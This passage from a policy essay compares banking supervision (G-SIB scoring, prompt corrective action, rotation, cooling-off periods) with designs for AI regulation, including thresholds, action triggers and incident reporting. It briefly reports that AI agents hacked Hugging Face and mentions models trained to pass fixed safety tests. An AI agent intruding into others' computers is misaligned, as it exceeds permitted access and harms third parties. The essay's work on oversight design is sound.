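Publishing decisions with reasons lets outsiders check whether a supervisor treats companies alike. New York's law provides for little such publication. Incident reports are exempt from the state's disclosure law, and the office's annual report will contain only anonymous, combined information about incidents. Some secrecy is sensible, since a report might reveal how to steal a model. But the office could publish a short account of each closed case after a delay, including those where it decided to do nothing, which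 matter most because leniency usually takes the form of inaction.

Cooling-off periods stop officials from joining a company they have just overseen. Sheila Bair, who led the US deposit insurer during the financial crisis, wanted a lifetime ban, according to PBS. A lifetime ban would probably do more harm than good in AI. Lucca and colleagues warn that limits on job moves could make it harder to recruit able regulators, and their evidence doesn't suggest that job-seeking makes regulators lenient. A ban of a year or so, limited to companies the official had personally examined, would remove the most obvious temptation with less harm to recruitment. Officials who come from an AI laboratory should also have to sell their shares in it, since those could be worth more than many years of government salary.

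Rotation moves examiners between companies before they get too comfortable. When a new team took over supervision of Silicon Valley Bank, it soon found weaknesses that the regional examiners had missed. But examiners who move take their knowledge of the company with them, and an AI office with only three technical experts has few ways to rotate them. Rotation also doesn't correct an outlook that the whole office shares.

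Outsiders like Beim are better placed to notice a shared outlook. The episode at the New York Fed also shows that reviewers need control over their own text. For AI, they also need independent funding. Academic capture, in which companies influence researchers through funding and access to computing power, came up in ten of Wei and colleagues' interviews. A reviewer who depends on a laboratory for computing power will find it harder to criticise that laboratory's supervisor.

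A New York law copied from California's would still add a second enforcer, although one of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between signing such a copy and vetoing the bill. The copy lets New York's Attorney General, who is separate from the state's AI office, sue a developer that California's Attorney General has decided to leave alone.

A second enforcer helps less if companies can hide evidence from both. Suppose each enforcer would overlook 30% of violations, independently of the other. Together they would miss only 9%. If companies hid a fifth of all violations from both, the two would miss that 20% plus 9% of the rest, or about 27%. A single enforcer would then miss 44%, so the second would still be worth having, but companies would have hidden most of the violations that both missed.

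## Designs that combine a line with judgement

A second enforcer is one protection against a lenient supervisor, and a fixed threshold can be another if the law uses it to limit what officials may decide or to force a decision they would rather put off. Financial and AI law offer four such combinations of threshold and judgement. They differ most in what happens when the authority does nothing, as FSOC and Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors often did.

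| Design | What the number does | What the authority decides | If the authority does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for coverage, judgement for intensity | Settles which firms the law covers | How closely to watch each one | Covered firms still owe the basic duties |
| Threshold that a firm can rebut and an authority can reach below | Settles who must prove their case | Exceptions in both directions | Every firm stays on its side of the threshold |
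| Score that judgement can adjust | Ranks firms on several measures | Rare corrections | The score stands |
| Judgement with fixed triggers | Marks the point where officials must act | Everything before that point | The law still demands action at the trigger |

Euro-area banking largely uses a threshold to decide which banks are covered and judgement to decide how intensively to supervise them. For example, the European Central Bank (ECB) decides how much extra capital each large bank needs. New York also uses a threshold for coverage, but gave its AI office little discretion over how intensively to supervise developers. The EU's AI Act uses a rebuttable threshold. The other two designs have no full counterpart in AI law, but both have applied to banks for years.

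### Scoring the largest banks

After 2008, regulators wanted the banks whose failure would do the most damage to hold more capital. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, scores the world's largest banks every year on 13 indicators. Its *Global systemically important banks* sets out the weight of each indicator.

| Category (20% each) | Indicators and weights |
|---|---|
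| Size | Total exposures, 20% |
| Cross-border activity | Claims, 10%; liabilities, 10% |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on other financial firms, 6.67%; debts to them, 6.67%; securities issued, 6.67% |
| Substitutability (how hard the bank would be to replace) | Assets held for customers, 6.67%; payments, 6.67%; underwriting, 3.33%; trading volume, 3.33% |
| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives, 6.67%; hard-to-value assets, 6.67%; securities held for trading or sale, 6.67% |

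Each indicator measures a bank's share of the total for a sample of about 75 banks:

indicator score = 10,000 × (the bank's amount / the sample's total).

A bank with 3% of the sample's exposures therefore scores 300 for size. The overall score is the average of the five categories. Araujo, Coffinet and El Fathi (2023), in *A specific regulatory framework for global systemically important banks*, give the 2022 scores of BNP Paribas, a French bank:

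(277 + 301 + 226 + 317 + 603) / 5 ≈ 345.

The large number is for cross-border activity. According to the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*, a score of 130 puts a bank on the list, and higher scores require it to hold more extra capital. The numbers of banks come from 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a Chinese news report on the latest list.

| Score | Extra capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets | Banks, November 2026 |
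|---|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |
| 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 (JPMorgan) |
| 530–629 | 3.5% | None |

For a bank with €700 billion of risk-weighted assets, each half-point is worth €3.5 billion of capital.

Supervisors can move a bank to a different band, or add a bank that scores below 130 to the list. The Basel Committee expects this to be rare. Supervisors must document their reasons, and may consider only how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely it is to fail. Because home supervisors may be tempted to favour their own banks, they need a stronger case to lower a bank's requirement than to raise it. Foreign authorities may be tempted to burden their banks' competitors, so they need a stronger case to raise it.

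The best-documented use of this judgement helped BNP Paribas. Its score of 345 called for 2% extra capital, but supervisors set 1.5%. They relied on a method that the ECB had published that June, in ECB's *Governing Council statement on the treatment of the European banking union* (2022). The ECB recalculates a bank's score as if its business in other banking-union countries were domestic, then deducts 66% of the difference. If the recalculated score were 315, for instance, the adjusted score would be

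345 − 0.66 × (345 − 315) ≈ 325,

which is in the 1.5% band. The adjustment can lower a bank by only one band and can't take it off the list.

This is judgement in name only, because the ECB applies the same formula to every bank in the banking union. That makes it harder to grant special favours, but the formula itself may favour particular banks. BNP Paribas was the only bank to benefit in each of the first two years, according to *EU exposures carve-out cuts BNPP’s G-Sib surcharge once more*. The Financial Services Forum, a trade group for large American banks, complained in *The Unlevel Playing Field Gets Even Steeper* that nobody had published a detailed proposal for comment. The group's members compete with BNP Paribas, but the complaint is fair. An adjustment for the banking union also comes close to rewarding the quality of a jurisdiction's arrangements for handling failed banks, which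 supervisors should ignore under the Basel Committee's principles.

In November 2026, BNP Paribas moved up to the 2% band and the Japanese bank MUFG moved down to 1% (Walker, 2026, *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief*). BNP Paribas's increase is based on December 2025 data and takes effect in January 2028. By then, the bank expects to face a separate 2% requirement as an important bank within Europe (BNP Paribas, 2026), and only the higher of the two counts. The new band would therefore add nothing to its risk-weighted requirement, but it would raise the minimum ratio of capital to total exposures from 3.85% to 4.10%.

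Scoring by share is attractive for AI because the threshold moves with the industry. On the Basel Committee's totals, a bank with €1 trillion of exposures would have scored 151 for size in 2013 but 89 in 2024. A compute threshold set as a share of all frontier training would rise as that total grew, without a new law. But the scores would not change if every developer's models became twice as dangerous.

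Averaging is a bigger problem. A bank that scored 600 in one category and nothing in the other four would have an overall score of 120 and stay off the list. An AI developer whose model was exceptionally good at designing pathogens but otherwise unremarkable could stay off a similar list. An AI score would need a separate test for any single ability dangerous enough to justify listing the developer. Developers might also learn to lower their scores on the measuring date, as banks do.

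### Capital levels that force supervisors to act

Congress tried the opposite approach after the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s. Supervisors had let many insolvent thrifts stay open in the hope that they would recover. Suppose one of these thrifts, with no net worth, could make an investment that is equally likely to gain $10 million or lose $15 million. The expected loss is $2.5 million, but the owners want to make the investment because they keep any gain and the deposit insurer pays for any loss. Each month's delay looked cheaper to officials than closing a thrift, but the eventual clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

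A 1991 law took away much of supervisors' discretion to wait. It requires "prompt corrective action", a set of steps that become stricter as a bank's capital falls. Supervisors use four capital ratios, and falling short on any one of them puts a bank in a lower category. The table shows two of the four, at the levels that apply to most banks.

| Category | Main capital ratio | Capital as a share of total assets | What must follow |
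|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 6.5% or more | 5% or more | Nothing |
| Adequately capitalised | 4.5% or more | 4% or more | Limits on deposits obtained through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4.5% | Below 4% | A plan to restore capital, normally within 45 days; limits on growth, acquisitions and new branches |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | Below 3% | At least one stronger measure, such as selling shares or replacing managers; limits on executives' pay |
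| Critically undercapitalised | Not used | Tangible equity of 2% or less | Closure or government control within 90 days, unless officials document why another step is better |

The triggers only set a minimum response, and supervisors keep their judgement above these levels. They can treat a bank as if it were one category lower because of unsafe practices, though they can't use this power to class it as critically undercapitalised.

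The law had some effect on banks. *The Impact of FDICIA and Prompt Corrective Action on Bank Capital and Risk* (Aggarwal and Jacques, 2001) found that banks raised their capital ratios after it took effect without taking on more credit risk to compensate. But *Will Legislated Early Intervention Prevent the Next Banking Crisis?* (Peek and Rosengren, 1997) found that the law would have changed little in the New England banking crisis of around 1990, because supervisors there had usually intervened before capital fell to the trigger levels.

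UNSW CLMR's *Government Accountability Office Reports On Prompt Corrective Action Framework* explains that the law was meant to limit the deposit insurer's losses. In a 2011 study of the law's results during the financial crisis, GAO, Congress's investigators, found that every bank that had gone through the process since 2008 and then failed had cost the insurer money. As a share of assets, the insurer's losses on these banks were similar to its losses on failed banks that had not gone through the process.

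The triggers come late because a bank's capital falls only when it records its losses. Silicon Valley Bank's group had a main capital ratio of 12.1% at the end of 2022, nearly twice the level for a well-capitalised bank, and the bank failed ten weeks later. GAO's *After 2023 Bank Failures, Here’s Our Roadmap* makes the same point about Signature Bank, which failed that weekend. Signature's supervisor did not substantially downgrade it until the day before it failed, according to regreport.info's *Regulators, with prior knowledge of issues at failed banks, missed early opportunities* (2023).

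In 2011 GAO recommended that regulators consider triggers based on something other than capital. In March 2024 it asked Congress to consider requiring such triggers, and suggested basing them on interest-rate risk, concentrated assets and poor management.

A trigger meant to make officials act helps only if it doesn't depend on their judgement. Poor management would therefore be a weak trigger, because someone has to decide that management is poor. At Silicon Valley Bank, examiners postponed that decision by six months. A breach of the bank's own limits on interest-rate risk would have worked better, because the breaches began years before the failure and identifying them required no judgement.

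Officials can also delay putting the triggers in place. In 2024, GAO found that the Federal Reserve had not implemented parts of a law on early intervention (regreport.info, *Weaknesses in process for escalating supervisory concerns need to be addressed*, 2024). Federal Reserve officials replied that other rules achieved much of what the law intended. If Congress wants to bind a supervisor, writing the trigger into the statute is safer than asking the supervisor to write it.

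### What could force action on AI

AI developers have no capital ratio, so a trigger for AI would have to be an event. A missed report is the easiest event to establish, because the office only has to check a date. New York can already fine a large developer for a missing disclosure statement, but nothing obliges the state's AI office to look further. A law could require the office to examine any developer whose report was more than two weeks late. This would catch disorganised developers and some that were hiding something, but not a developer that filed misleading reports on time.

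A failed evaluation is better evidence of danger and can come before anyone is hurt. But Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a model's dangerous properties decide whether a law applies, developers have a reason not to look for them. A law that forced a response to a bad test result would create the same incentive. It could reduce that incentive by making the test compulsory, having an outsider run it, and treating a skipped test as a failed one. It would also need a pass mark set in advance, such as refusing 99% of a secret set of requests for help with a pathogen. Somebody would have to replace the requests regularly, or developers would train their models to pass.

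A serious incident is the most persuasive trigger, but it usually comes latest and depends on developers reporting their own failures. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that compliance can be low even when reporting is mandatory, as with reactions to vaccines. Some systems, such as NASA's confidential one for aviation safety incidents, encourage reports by protecting the people who make them. If reporting an incident automatically led to a ban on the model, developers would have a strong reason to classify incidents as not reportable. An automatic examination would be milder, and the law could reserve automatic penalties for incidents that a developer concealed.

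Bommasani and colleagues would start with a narrow definition of reportable events, because broad definitions have sometimes made useful reports hard to find. A narrow definition, however, conflicts with an AI supervisor's need to learn from near misses. A law could use two definitions, a broad one for events that developers must report and a narrow one for events that require the supervisor to act. The narrow definition might include any case in which a model breaks into another organisation's computers. Such a rule would have required an examination after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

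Automatic action can also be wrong. A model might fail a test because the test was faulty, and withdrawing it could disrupt hospitals or businesses that rely on it. At its strictest level, the banking law lets officials choose another course if they document their reasons. An AI law could do the same and require them to publish a summary, which would make them publicly accountable even for a decision to do nothing.

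### Several thresholds in one law

A law can also rely less on any one number by using several. Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing a measure that fits the purpose of each duty. Legislators can use headcount or revenue to spare start-ups, the results of tests for dangerous abilities to prevent misuse, and the number of users to prevent widespread disruption. The EU's Digital Services Act already puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

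Bommasani and colleagues also ask whether outsiders can check each measure. An outsider can repeat a test of a model's abilities but may have no way to see the training data. Experts disagree about which tests to trust, though, and the developer of an open model may not know how many people use it. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want legislators to be able to replace a measure altogether, not just change its value.

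President Biden's executive order added a second compute threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than its general one, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The lower threshold reflected a judgement about which abilities were dangerous, but developers could still calculate whether a model exceeded it.

How a law combines its thresholds matters as much as where it sets them. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a law could apply to developers that meet both of two tests or to those that meet either one. Requiring both makes the law cover fewer harmless developers but miss more dangerous ones, and requiring only one does the reverse. The state laws require both for their upper tier.

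### Four invented developers

Four hypothetical developers show how much the results of these designs differ. All four offer their models in the EU, California and New York, and each had the same revenue last year as this year. Training costs are based on the chip prices assumed earlier, and the figures for annual AI research and development spending are guesses.

- A laboratory has $20 billion in revenue and a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which cost about $560 million. It spends $12 billion a year on research.
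- A start-up has $60 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which cost about $225 million. It spends $450 million a year.
- A software company has $900 million in revenue and a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which cost about $9 million. The model does nearly as well on tests as much larger ones. The company spends $250 million a year.
- A biology firm has $5 million in revenue. It spends $11,000 on chips to fine-tune an open model that someone else trained on protein sequences with 10^24 FLOP. Its whole research budget is $2 million.

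The table uses Ball and Ramakrishnan's illustrative spending trigger of $1 billion a year. The last column shows a hypothetical law with no thresholds, under which an authority names each developer.

| Developer | EU | California and New York | $1 billion spending trigger | Designation alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Systemic-risk duties | Upper tier | Covered | Almost certainly covered |
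| Start-up | Systemic-risk duties, unless it rebuts the presumption | Lower tier | Not covered | Probably covered, once the authority knows about the model |
| Software company | Basic duties; the Commission can designate the model | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if the authority takes the test results seriously |
| Biology firm | Probably not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered only if somebody alerts the authority |

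The laboratory is the only case on which all four approaches agree. Any reasonable threshold would cover it, so for the largest developers the choice between a fixed threshold and supervisory judgement mainly affects how intensive the oversight is.

The designs differ most in how they treat the start-up. Its model took 40% as much compute as the laboratory's, and the EU gives both developers the same duties. The spending trigger excludes the start-up, and would do so even if its budget doubled. A law with thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $1 billion in spending would cover it if passing either were enough, but not if both were required. The states' lower tier is a weak compromise because it requires little and carries no fines. A supervisor with discretion over how closely to oversee each developer could require an outside test before release, because the danger lies in the release, and exempt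 the start-up from the annual paperwork.

The software company has a strong model and could easily afford an audit, but none of the thresholds puts it under more than the EU's basic duties. Its model is 20% below the EU's threshold, within the 30% error the Commission accepts. A revenue threshold alone would cover the company, but it would also cover every other business of that size that trained a minor model. The EU's designation criteria are more useful here, because the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if it has at least 10,000 business users in the EU. If the company's business customers pay $50,000 a year on average, it has about 18,000 of them, and 10,000 may be in the EU. Even then, the Commission would have to decide to designate the model, and it has no deadline for doing so.

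If the regime relied on designation alone, the software company's position would depend on how busy the authority was, and the company might replace the model before the authority decided.

The biology firm falls below every threshold because its revenue, spending and compute are all tiny. Its fine-tuning uses 1% of the original model's compute, far below the EU's one-third threshold. The European Commission might not be able to designate the firm's model either, because it can designate only general-purpose models, and a model that handles only protein sequences probably isn't one. The Biden order's biology threshold would have applied to the original model, which used ten times that amount of compute, but not clearly to a firm that fine-tuned it.

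Most firms like this one are harmless, and an authority that relied on designation could not tell which were not. A threshold based on subject matter could at least bring these firms to its notice. For example, anyone who fine-tuned a biology model above 10^23 FLOP might have to register and run a short safety test, whatever the firm's size. Legislators would have to accept many false positives, so complying would need to cost each firm hundreds of dollars rather than tens of thousands.
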